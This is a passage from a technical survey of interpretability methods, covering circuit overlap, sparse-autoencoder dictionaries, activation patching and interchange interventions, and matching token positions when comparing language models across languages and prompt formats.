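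The graphs also miss a crucial step. The "opposite" features seem to produce "large" partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, which the transcoder can't represent because it replaces only the MLP layers. ACC++ has roughly the reverse weakness, since it explains attention but stops at the MLP layers. One method could therefore detect a language difference that the other misses.

### How a dictionary can split or merge a concept

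Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoder's training and number of features affect which concepts get their own feature, so either can change the measured overlap even when the model stays the same.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one might have a single feature for "blue square". Training rewards the larger dictionary for this, because one active feature replaces two. The same could happen with meaning and language:

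| Dictionary | Active on "small" | Active on "petit" | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for meaning only | Small | Small | 1.00 |
| Separate features for meaning and language | Small, English | Small, French | 0.33 |
| One feature per combination | Small in English | Small in French | 0.00 |

Leask and colleagues found counterparts to both extremes in dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Smaller dictionaries missed some information altogether, and larger ones had features that combined several concepts. For example, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

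Splitting can also be partial. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive wherever a more specialised one replaces it. A feature for "small" might be active in English and Chinese but not in French, where a feature for "petit" is active instead. This may help explain why, in Karne's study, features with labels about meaning missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. The model might also represent Serbian differently, and the miss rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

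A dictionary that is too small can merge concepts instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such a dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately by combining features that tend to occur together. Suppose a model has one feature for all Romance languages and another for Portuguese. Because the Portuguese feature is active only when the Romance one is, a small dictionary might combine them into one feature that also responds to Spanish. The two languages would then look identical, even though the model has a separate feature for Portuguese.

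Repeating the comparison with several dictionaries is a simple check. Karne varied both the number of features and how many are active at once, and the pattern held. This is more convincing than a result from a single dictionary, but all the dictionaries could still tend to combine or split the same concepts.

### Is any unit privileged?

The model's architecture defines its heads and MLP layers, so every researcher who studies GPT-2 small gets the same 156 components and can ablate any of them. But one head can have several functions, so a shared head is weak evidence of a shared function.

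Leask and colleagues ask whether features could be canonical units, meaning unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Their results suggest that simply training larger dictionaries won't produce such units. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task and leave open whether canonical units exist.

The directions in ACC++ come straight from the model's weights, so they don't depend on a separately trained dictionary, but they aren't necessarily the model's own units. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions gives the same query–key matrix, so the choice of directions is arbitrary. A signal can also lie between two directions. If it rotates from 44 to 46 degrees away from u₁, towards u₂, the old and new signals have a cosine similarity above 0.999. But if ACC++ kept only the larger component of each signal, it would list u₁ in one condition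 and u₂ in the other, and the IoU would be 0. Cosine similarity between whole signals, which Franco and colleagues also report, is less sensitive to this.

### A baseline for every unit

Chance overlap falls quickly as the units get finer. Franco and colleagues count 10,296 possible edges into GPT-2 small's heads. The graphs used for EAP have about three times as many, mainly because they count edges into each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Two random sets of 150 from the 10,296 edges would have an IoU of about 0.007. With 64 directions for every edge, there are 658,944 edge–direction pairs, and two random sets of 150 pairs would have an IoU of about 0.0001, so almost any overlap between signals would beat chance.

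The highest overlap one could expect also falls, because small changes in the prompt affect fine units more. A raw IoU of 0.30 for signals might be as impressive as 0.80 for nodes. One rough way to compare them is to ask how far the overlap between languages lies from an unrelated task's overlap towards the overlap between two samples in one language:

relative overlap = (between languages − unrelated task) / (same language − unrelated task)

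| Unit (made-up values) | Unrelated task | Between languages | Same language | Relative overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Signals | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

By raw IoU, the languages appear to share most of their nodes but few of their signals. The last column still shows less sharing of signals than of nodes, but the difference is much smaller.

Baselines can differ between models even for the same kind of unit. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared features for 30 Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the IoU for identical sentences rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the IoU for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The gap between them therefore grew by 0.36, from 0.08 to 0.44, while the IoU for identical sentences rose by only 0.15.

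### Matching the unit to the claim

Heads or edges are usually the right unit for a claim about location. If someone disables a head to remove a behaviour in English, the effect on French depends mainly on whether the model also relies on that head in French, and less on which signals reach the head.

Claims about function need a finer description, and the answer can still depend on how one states the function. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies a name to the output in both name orders, so its function is the same in that sense, but how it finds the name appears to differ. The model can therefore use the same name mover in both orders and still identify the recipient in a different way.

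The relevant unit for predicting an intervention's effect is whatever the researcher changes. Lindsey and colleagues swapped groups of features, and the swaps worked in all three languages even though only 10 of the 27 multilingual features were influential in every one. A feature-by-feature score would have understated what the languages share. Counting shared heads could instead overstate the overlap between the circuits for the two name orders. Both contain head 9.9, but the results suggest that it responds to different signals in each. If so, copying its incoming signals from a giver-first prompt into a recipient-first prompt should often fail to direct it to the right name.

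## Swapping activations between prompt formats

Unlike overlap scores and circuit transfer, an interchange intervention can test whether a component represents information in the same way in two conditions.

The test starts with a hypothesis about what the activation represents, for example that a head's output represents whether a sentence is grammatical, both when a model rates the sentence from 1 to 5 and when it answers yes or no. A researcher saves the head's output on a rating prompt with a grammatical sentence (the source), then runs a yes/no prompt with an ungrammatical sentence (the base) and replaces the head's output with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer "Yes", which is neither the source's answer nor the base's.

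| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Yes | The activation carries the judgement in a form that works in both formats |
| 5 | The activation carries the rating prompt's answer |
| No | The head doesn't carry the judgement, its code differs between formats, or other parts outweigh it |
| Anything else | The patch has disrupted the model |

### Scoring the predictions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) puts this idea in formal terms. The hypothesis becomes a causal model, a short chain of steps such as sentence → judgement → answer. The researcher makes the same swap twice, once on the judgement in the causal model and once on the activation in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. Over many pairs of prompts, this gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

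IIA = pairs on which the patched network gives the causal model's output / all pairs tested

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), an IIA of 100% means the causal model is a perfect abstraction of the network, and lower values measure how closely it approximates the network.

A network can answer every input correctly and still have an IIA below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with four possible inputs and two intermediate variables. Each variable allows 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network gets all four inputs right, but its output differs from the causal model's on six of the swaps, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

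IIA can also be high for an irrelevant component. Suppose the source and base have the same correct judgement in 70 of 100 pairs. Patching a head that has no effect on the output leaves every answer unchanged, which is correct for those 70 pairs, so the head scores 70% overall despite scoring 0% on the other 30. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* avoids this by focusing on pairs where the swap changes the output.

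### A shared evaluator in models that grade text

Feldhus and colleagues used this kind of test to study why a model's verdict can change with the prompt format. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. The researchers hypothesize that the model computes one judgement, which format-specific parts near the output then turn into a number or a word.

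The researchers traced one circuit on rating prompts and another on classification prompts about the same texts, and they call the intersection the Latent Evaluator. In Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits for judging grammar contained 17 attention heads in total. Three were in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the classification circuit.

They then saved the shared evaluator's activations on a rating prompt that the model scored above 4, and inserted them into a classification prompt that would otherwise get a negative label. If the activations carry the judgement, the label should become "Yes" or, for inference, "Entailment". The percentages of pairs that flipped were:

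| What the model judges | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (CoLA) | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews (Yelp) | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness of responses (RewardBench) | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

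\* 26 pairs or fewer

Qwen2.5-7B flipped on at least 99% of pairs for inference, similarity and helpfulness, and its answers stayed within the classification labels. But 11 of the 24 combinations had flip rates below 10%. Some of the other rates are very uncertain. Llama's 25% on grammar, for instance, comes from two of eight pairs and has a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 59%.

All these transfers go from a positive rating to a negative classification prompt, so the high flip rates could have another explanation. Qwen2.5-7B might tend to answer "Yes" whenever these components are disturbed, regardless of the source text. Inserting activations from a text that the model rated 1 would test this, because the answer should stay "No" if the source text matters.

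### Where the failures come from

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the shared evaluator computes a stable judgement and that the failures occur because the output stage in some models doesn't convert the inserted activations into a label. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations may instead be specific to the format. In that case, the two formats would use the same components, but those components would encode information differently in each.

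One of their arguments is that the inserted judgement may spread over the three inference labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) without strongly favouring any of them. They examined late components of Gemma-3-27B with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into token scores. On inference, the most favoured label scored only about 2.7 times as high as the least favoured, compared with about 19 times on similarity.

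This can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 99.1% of inference pairs with the same three labels, while Gemma-3-27B flipped on none of the grammar pairs, which have only two labels. If the judgement had spread over the labels, the probability of "Entailment" should also have risen somewhat, but in Gemma-3-27B it was 8.0% before and after the patch.

Their steering experiment gives stronger evidence, though it seems to favour the rival explanation. They averaged the difference in the evaluator's activations between favourable and unfavourable prompts, then added twice this average to the activations on new prompts. They measured the effect on the expected rating, the average of the ratings from 1 to 5 weighted by the model's probability for each. The results for similarity ratings were:

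| Model | No steering | Direction from another task's rating prompts | Direction from the same task's yes/no prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

Adding a direction found on grammar or inference ratings raised similarity ratings in every model, but adding the direction found on yes/no similarity prompts mostly had little effect or lowered them. The simplest explanation is that the models represent the judgement differently on yes/no prompts, because the last two columns differ only in the added direction, and the rating output stage evidently works with one taken from rating prompts. Feldhus and colleagues instead take the result as further evidence that the output stage can't turn a categorical judgement into a rating.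 This comparison covers only one task, and averaging over prompts could have hidden a shared signal.

Two other analyses give mixed evidence. The logit lens showed similar results for rating and classification prompts in the late-middle layers, with words like "confirm" and "verify" favoured for both, and the results diverged into numbers and labels only at the end. This supports a shared judgement, although Feldhus and colleagues note that it is only correlational. But they also found features in the MLP layers of Gemma-3-12B's rating circuits, from layer 25 onwards, that signal that the next token will be a number, whatever the rating. If any of those layers belong to the shared evaluator, the patch also carries this signal into a prompt that needs a word.

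Feldhus and colleagues also tried the reverse, moving activations from a confident positive classification into a rating prompt with a predicted rating below 4. The expected rating rose for most pairs in most combinations of model and task, but usually by very little. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, it rose on 97% of the review pairs, by an average of 0.02. The predicted rating reached 4 or 5 on fewer than 7% of pairs, except in Llama on helpfulness (58%) and Gemma-3-12B on similarity (38%). In Qwen2.5-7B, the expected grammar rating fell from 2.29 to 1.65. The researchers had predicted small shifts without a change of rating because five ratings compete, but the same result would occur if the two formats encoded the judgment differently. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B fits the second explanation better.

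Some of the failures may not be due to format. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for reviews and helpfulness recovered almost none of the model's judgement even on rating prompts, so there was little reason to expect their shared part to transfer it to another format. Ablating shared edges also harmed classification much less than rating, which suggests that classification has backup routes that could still carry the original "No" after a patch.

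Inserting the evaluator's activations from a positive yes/no prompt into a negative one would help separate these explanations, because both prompts use the same format. If the answer flips, the output stage works and these components carry enough of the judgement to change the answer, so a failed transfer from rating prompts suggests that the two formats encode the judgement differently. If the answer doesn't flip, the failed transfer between formats isn't evidence about whether they share an encoding.

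### When the patch copies the answer

A patch can also succeed without showing that the two formats have anything in common. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that some patches always reproduce the source prompt's output exactly. One replaces the residual stream at every position of a layer, if the two prompts have the same length. Another replaces the final layer's output at the last position. Smaller patches near the output can come close to reproducing the source prompt's output.

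When the two prompt formats use different answer words, the output shows whether the swap merely copied the answer. In the judge study, copying would have produced "5" instead of "Yes". Two wordings of a yes/no question don't allow this check, because the predicted answer and the copied answer would both be "Yes".

Reversing one of the questions restores the difference between transferring the model's judgement and copying its answer. For example, the source prompt might ask whether a grammatical sentence is acceptable, and the base prompt whether an ungrammatical one is unacceptable. The model normally answers "Yes" to both. Transferring the favourable judgement should change the base's answer to "No", while copying the answer would leave it at "Yes". A general tendency to answer "Yes" after a patch could not explain a change to "No" either.

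### Activations outside their normal range

Patching can produce combinations of activations that never occur on ordinary prompts. Suppose part A outputs 1 on rating prompts and 0 on yes/no prompts, and part B does the opposite. A later unit fires only when both output 1, so it never fires on ordinary prompts. Copying A's output from a rating prompt into a yes/no prompt makes the unit fire, which could change the answer even though each output is normal on its own.

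*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or subcircuit that, like this one, is inactive on natural activations but influences behaviour after an intervention. An altered activation is divergent if it lies outside the set that the intended class of inputs naturally produces. Some divergences are harmless, for example if nothing downstream responds to them, so finding one doesn't by itself invalidate a result.

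One control compares the patched activations with those on ordinary prompts in the base format, checking combinations of values as well as single values. Another inserts something equally large but irrelevant. Feldhus and colleagues did this for steering in Gemma-3-12B, using ten sets of random directions with the same lengths as the real ones. The real directions from inference raised the expected similarity rating from 3.44 to 4.61, while every random set lowered it, to between 1.80 and 2.21. The increase therefore depended on the particular direction. Because the random directions also moved the rating by more than a point, "no change" is a poor baseline. For whole-activation transfers, activations from an unrelated rating prompt would be a comparable control.

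### Directions that work through dormant pathways

Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, in the hope of moving the judgement and leaving the rest alone. If b and s are the base and source activations and v is a vector of length 1, then

patched activation = b + ((s − b) · v) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction v by training it until the patch produces the desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along such a direction can produce that output even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

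Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x. The units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant. It would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so only the third unit carries the input to the output.

A base input of 1 has hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 has hidden state (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the base hidden state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit, even though that unit hasn't changed. The patch activates the dormant second unit using the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first unit.

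Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to carry the order of the two names, although Wang and colleagues had found no important role for that MLP. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name, so 100% would remove the preference entirely:

| What the patch replaces | Reduction |
|---|---|
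| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Copying everything the MLP computed slightly increased the right answer's lead, but copying only one direction nearly halved it. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. A direction trained on the residual stream after layer 8 had an effect of 140.7%, which fell only to 127.5% after a similar removal. Further tests of how the model uses this direction supported the view that it encodes name order.

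These comparisons suggest three controls for a learned direction: patching the whole component, patching the direction without its disconnected part, and checking how much each part varies on ordinary prompts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can also reject a good explanation. They apply the test to the third unit in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct location. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so by this test the third unit also looks like an illusion.

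They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of pairs. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component can shift the logits consistently without changing the answer, since several components may contribute to the same signal. The reply shows that the removal test isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't account for the −8%. Even if the trained direction reveals something the network could do, patching the whole MLP gives no evidence that the network does it on these prompts.

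Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general explanation. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation has an opposite effect. In one of their examples, the whole activation has an effect of 1, the best direction 1.207, and the rest −0.207. The usual way of training DAS rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such directions.

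Their experiments suggest that the problem is widespread. In six small models, patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect at 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region, but DAS found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of them. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead removed most of the excess.

They recommend reporting the effect of swapping each learned direction next to the effect of swapping the whole activation. If swapping the whole activation has no effect, an effect from the learned direction isn't evidence that the network uses that location. But a misleading direction can also pass this check. In the small network with three units, swapping the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole hidden state.

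The check can also mislead when the prompts differ in format. A whole activation from a rating prompt may carry the signal to answer with a number as well as the judgement, so patching it into a yes/no prompt could fail even if patching only the judgement direction legitimately succeeds. Patching the whole activation between two yes/no prompts would be a fairer reference.

### The same tasks in text and images

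In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared two formats that differ much more than a rating and a label do. They gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In the counting task, for example, the model has to say how many bananas there are in either a list of words or a picture. The models were usually more accurate with text.

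They divided each circuit by position into components that process the data (the list or picture), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. Then they calculated the IoU between formats and rescaled it so that random circuits of the same sizes would score 0 and identical circuits 1:

normalised IoU = (IoU − random IoU) / (1 − random IoU)

The average was close to 0 for the data, 0.12 for the question and 0.38 for the last token. The researchers then swapped one part of the text circuit at a time with the corresponding part of the image circuit. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the question or last-token parts, but swapping the data parts was no better than using random components.

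Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components perform equivalent functions on the question and the answer. But their test is a form of circuit transfer, so it doesn't show that a state from a text prompt would work in an image prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers moved activations only within a single image prompt. Image states became more similar to text states in later layers, perhaps too late for the rest of the model to benefit, so the researchers copied image states from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The same procedure helped text prompts less in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The result suggests that image states in the early layers contribute to the gap, but the experiment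 didn't test whether text and image states are interchangeable.

A direct test could use a text prompt that lists three bananas and an image prompt that shows one banana and asks for the number of bananas plus one. The researcher would take an activation thought to represent the count in the text prompt and copy it into the model's run on the image prompt. If the model represents the count the same way in both formats, its answer should change from 2 to 4, whereas copying the text prompt's answer would give 3.

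## Matching token positions across languages

To move an activation from an English prompt to a Spanish one, a researcher has to decide which Spanish token should receive it. Take "I know Mary" and its translation, "Yo conozco a Mary". In an example that Gidi and colleagues give, the tokenizer splits "conozco" into "con", "oz" and "co". If each of the other words takes one token, as such common words usually do, the sentences line up like this:

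| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | I | know | Mary | – | – | – |
| Spanish | Yo | con | oz | co | a | Mary |

Copying the English activation at position 3 into position 3 of the Spanish run would put the activation for a name on a token in the middle of a verb. The patch would probably fail even if the model represented "Mary" identically in both languages. The mismatch can be much larger. *Languages are Modalities* (2025) cites a study by Petrov and colleagues in which the same text took up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

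Token positions can also shift within one language. The same tokenizer splits "conoces" (you know) into "con" and "oces", so changing the pronoun from "Yo" to "Tú" shortens the sentence by a token. The positions in a clean and a corrupted Spanish prompt would then no longer line up from the verb onwards.

Overlap scores and circuit transfer usually avoid the matching problem by ignoring token positions, so they can't show whether two conditions use the same edge at different positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for this in their sequence-copying task by scoring every edge separately at each position. Between 64% and 74% of the total score came from the position where the model makes its prediction. In Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b, the edge scores at that position had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between token-frequency ranges, compared with more than 0.99 within a range. The researchers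 don't treat this small difference as evidence of different functions, because they didn't run a transfer test with position-specific circuits.

### Choosing one token

The simplest solution is to patch only the final token, which every prompt has. But a patch there can't show how the model processed a particular word earlier in the prompt. If the patch is in a layer near the output, it may also just copy the source prompt's answer.

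At other layers, the same patch may do very little. In a preliminary test in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) patched the final token at a single layer between French prompts about two countries' capitals, which raised the probability of the source country's capital by only about 7%. They conclude that such a patch is too narrow, but the effect must also depend on the layer.

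Another option is to patch the last token of a chosen word. In a left-to-right model, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. At "con", the verb could still be "contar" (to count), and the model has processed the whole of "conozco" only at its last token, "co". Zhou and colleagues therefore patch the last token of the country's name, and Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) patch the last token of a word the model has to translate in *When Meanings Meet*. However, the word's earlier tokens keep their old activations, which later attention heads can still use.

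Both studies repeat the patch at every layer from a chosen one onwards. Zhou and colleagues call this span patching, although the span covers layers at one token, not several tokens. After a patch at one layer, the model keeps mixing the patched state with context from the target prompt, which may partly undo the change. Repeating the patch prevents this, and every later head that attends to the word reads the source's version of it. But if the patch succeeds, the researcher can't tell which layer's activation mattered. The patch also overwrites whatever the model would have computed at that position in the target prompt.

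Patching all the tokens of a word over several layers would also remove its old activations, but it requires a rule for words with different numbers of tokens. Copying the state for "know" into all three positions of "conozco" would give the model three copies of a complete verb, which would be rare in ordinary text. If that patch failed, the cause could be the unusual input rather than a difference between the languages.

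### Keeping only items that line up

Researchers can also discard the items that don't match. Gidi and colleagues compared heads between languages without matching positions, so they needed the clean and corrupted prompts to line up only within each language. In conjugating languages, their rule that a verb's two forms may differ only in the last token works out like this for four Spanish verbs:

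| Verb | "I" form | "You" form | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| comer (to eat) | como | comes | Yes |
| meter (to put) | met-o | met-es | Yes |
| esconder (to hide) | es-con-do | es-con-des | Yes |
| conocer (to know) | con-oz-co | con-oces | No |

They then removed the verbs that the model conjugated wrongly and included a language for a model only if at least 50 prompts remained. These two filters reduced the number of languages from 34 to 29. Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh were excluded for all six models, and the BLOOM and Llama models lost more of the other languages than the remaining models did.

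This selection could make languages look more similar than they are. The token filter favours verbs with a fixed stem and a changing ending, so it excludes "conocer", whose stem changes in "conozco". For irregular verbs, the model may have to recall a whole form instead of adding an ending, so the languages may differ more on these verbs. If the Spanish and Italian heatmaps had a correlation of 0.7 for regular verbs and 0.3 for irregular ones, a study that kept only regular verbs would report 0.7. The accuracy filter could have a similar effect if a model's correct answers in its weaker languages come mostly from parts of the model that its stronger languages also use.

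The token filter applied only to conjugating languages, which may have made that group more uniform and widened its apparent distance from Swedish or Chinese. It could also have lowered some of the similarities, because the task differs among the verbs it keeps. The model has to predict all of "como" right after the pronoun, whereas for "meto", "met" is already in the input and the model only has to predict the ending. If Spanish has mostly verbs of one kind and Finnish mostly the other, the two languages' heatmaps could differ for that reason alone. Separate results for one-token and longer verbs would show how much this affects the similarities.

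### Grouping tokens into spans

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) keeps prompts of different lengths by treating a run of tokens with the same role as a single position. It aims to fix a problem with position-blind circuits, which add up an edge's scores across positions. If an edge scores 5 at one position and −5 at another, the total is 0 and the edge drops out of the circuit, although it matters at both positions. On IOI in GPT-2 small, preventing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while keeping the method and changing the data sample changed only 3.9%.

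Their method has four steps:

1. Write a schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover every token. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", their hand-written schema has nine spans. Each name is a span of its own, and so are "to the store," and "gave a drink".
2. Score every edge at every token position. Within a position, this is ordinary EAP. Between positions, attention heads carry the information, using queries (what a token looks for), keys (what other tokens offer as a match) and values (what the head copies). The method replaces one of these vectors with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient.
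3. For each prompt, add up the scores of all the token-level edges that connect the same two spans through the same components. Then average these totals over the prompts.
4. Build the circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. To test faithfulness on a prompt, turn each span-level edge back into all the token-level edges it represents.

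Suppose the edges from "con", "oz" and "co" to the final token in a Spanish prompt score 0.1, 0 and 0.5. The edge from the verb span then scores their sum, 0.6. If the edge from "know" in the English prompt also scores 0.6, the verb matters equally in both languages. Summing the scores keeps the number of tokens from affecting the comparison.

Positive and negative scores can still cancel when they are added up within a span, which is the problem the method was meant to solve between positions. Circuit sizes are also harder to compare across languages. An attention edge between two one-token spans represents one token-level edge, but an edge between two three-token spans represents nine. An English circuit could therefore contain far fewer token-level edges than a circuit with the same number of span-level edges in a language whose words are split into many tokens.

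### Writing and checking a schema

Writing schemas by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, write them. It drafted a schema from each of three groups of five prompts, then merged the drafts into one. It also assigned every prompt's tokens to spans. An assignment is valid if the spans are in the right order and each token belongs to exactly one span. If more than about 20% of the sampled prompts failed this check, the process started again. The final schema had to work on at least 90% of the full dataset, and the researchers discarded the prompts where it failed.

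They ran the process three times for each task and used the run with the most valid assignments. In the selected runs, 92% to 100% of the assignments were valid, although one of the other runs reached only 48%. A valid assignment can still put a word in the wrong span. The model and a person applying the same schema labelled 82% to 100% of the spans identically.

Schemas worked better when Claude also received a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model was most sensitive. In the greater-than task, for example, the schema made with the mask split a starting year such as 1741 into "17" and "41", as the human schema did. The schema made without it put all four digits in one span, and small circuits were less faithful. The right spans can therefore depend on how the model does the task as well as on grammar. A schema that suits English could fit another language poorly and make its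 circuit look worse.

The researchers tested the method on IOI, the greater-than task and a test of gender bias, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They measured how often a circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. On all the tasks, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than position-blind ones. On greater-than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the reduction in size is automatic, because a position-blind circuit has to keep each edge at every position. Circuits from schemas written with the mask did about as well as those from human schemas. The researchers used only English prompts, so they did not test whether a shared schema works across languages.

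### Averaging over tokens

Averaging the activations of several tokens also produces one vector per word or sentence, whatever its length. Zhou and colleagues tried three versions on pairs of models that had each learned a single language. They compared the models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities among their items. The averages over 36 language pairs were:

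| What each vector represents | Translations | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens in a sentence | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The same, with more weight on later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Average of the tokens in one matched word | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The same models seem about half as similar when compared by word instead of by sentence. Sentence averages hide differences in word order, while comparisons of matched words are affected by those differences and by mistakes in the matching. Neither number is the true similarity, so two studies can be compared only if they average in the same way. A sentence average also has no single position in the model where a researcher could patch it.

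Matching words requires a word aligner, a program that links the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Ebing and Glavaš (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details*, studied aligners for a different task, copying labels such as "person" or "place" between translations. Some words had no link, and others were linked to several words that weren't next to each other. Copying labels along individual links consistently did worse than labelling everything between the first and last linked words, probably because word order often changes. Language-specific rules for finding word boundaries improved some results by up to 12.6% over splitting the text at spaces.

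A circuit study that relies on an aligner involves the same choices. Discarding sentences with missing links would reduce errors but favour sentences whose grammar is similar in both languages.

### Differences that alignment can't remove

Words that match perfectly across languages can still have different contexts. Zhou and colleagues used prompts like "The capital of France is", but the country comes first in their Chinese and Japanese versions. By the time a model reaches "France" in English, it has processed "The capital of", so its state can already encode that the sentence is about a capital. At the Chinese word for France, it has processed only that word. The two states could differ greatly even if the model handles both languages in the same way.

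Rewording the English prompt as "France's capital is" would help test the effect of word order, because the country would then come first in both languages. If the English and Chinese states at the country's name become more similar, word order caused at least part of the original difference.

Span schemas have the same limitation. An English circuit can have an edge from "capital" to "France", but a Chinese circuit can't, because "capital" comes after "France" in the Chinese sentence. Haklay and colleagues require every prompt in a dataset to have its spans in the same order. They had to use separate schemas for the two name orders in IOI, because a single schema would have put both names in one span and mixed their signals.

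Some words have no counterpart in the other language. Spanish puts "a" before "Mary" because she is a person and the object of the verb, and English has no equivalent word here. Haklay and colleagues allow empty spans if repeated attempts to fill them fail, so a schema could include "a" and leave its span empty in English. But if the Spanish circuit collects information about the object at "a", there is no English position to compare it with.

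Answers that span several tokens cause a further problem. Zhou and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. Körner and colleagues warn that this can count a wrong answer as right, since words like "organ" and "organizer" may share a first token. In the Spanish example, a high probability for "con" could mean that the model is about to produce "conozco" or some other verb. Körner and colleagues therefore require the whole word to be correct, but this stricter rule also counts some reasonable answers as errors. For example, the model translated the French word "femme" as "woman" when the dataset expected "wife".

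The tokenizer can also make a task impossible in its existing prompt format. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave a valid answer on every greater-than prompt, while Llama-3-8B did so on none. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into its first three digits and its last digit, but the prompts end with the first two digits of a year. The model predicted blank space instead of the missing digits, so its score of 0% isn't evidence that it can't compare years.

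### Identical text under two tokenizers

Matching is much easier when two models process the same text. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) needed matching positions to train one feature dictionary for four models with different tokenizers. One tokenizer might keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The procedure builds a stretch of text from each tokenizer's tokens, extending whichever stretch is shortest until they all match. In this example, it adds "9" to "198" so that both stretches contain "1989". It then keeps the activation at the last token of each stretch, where every model has processed the same text.

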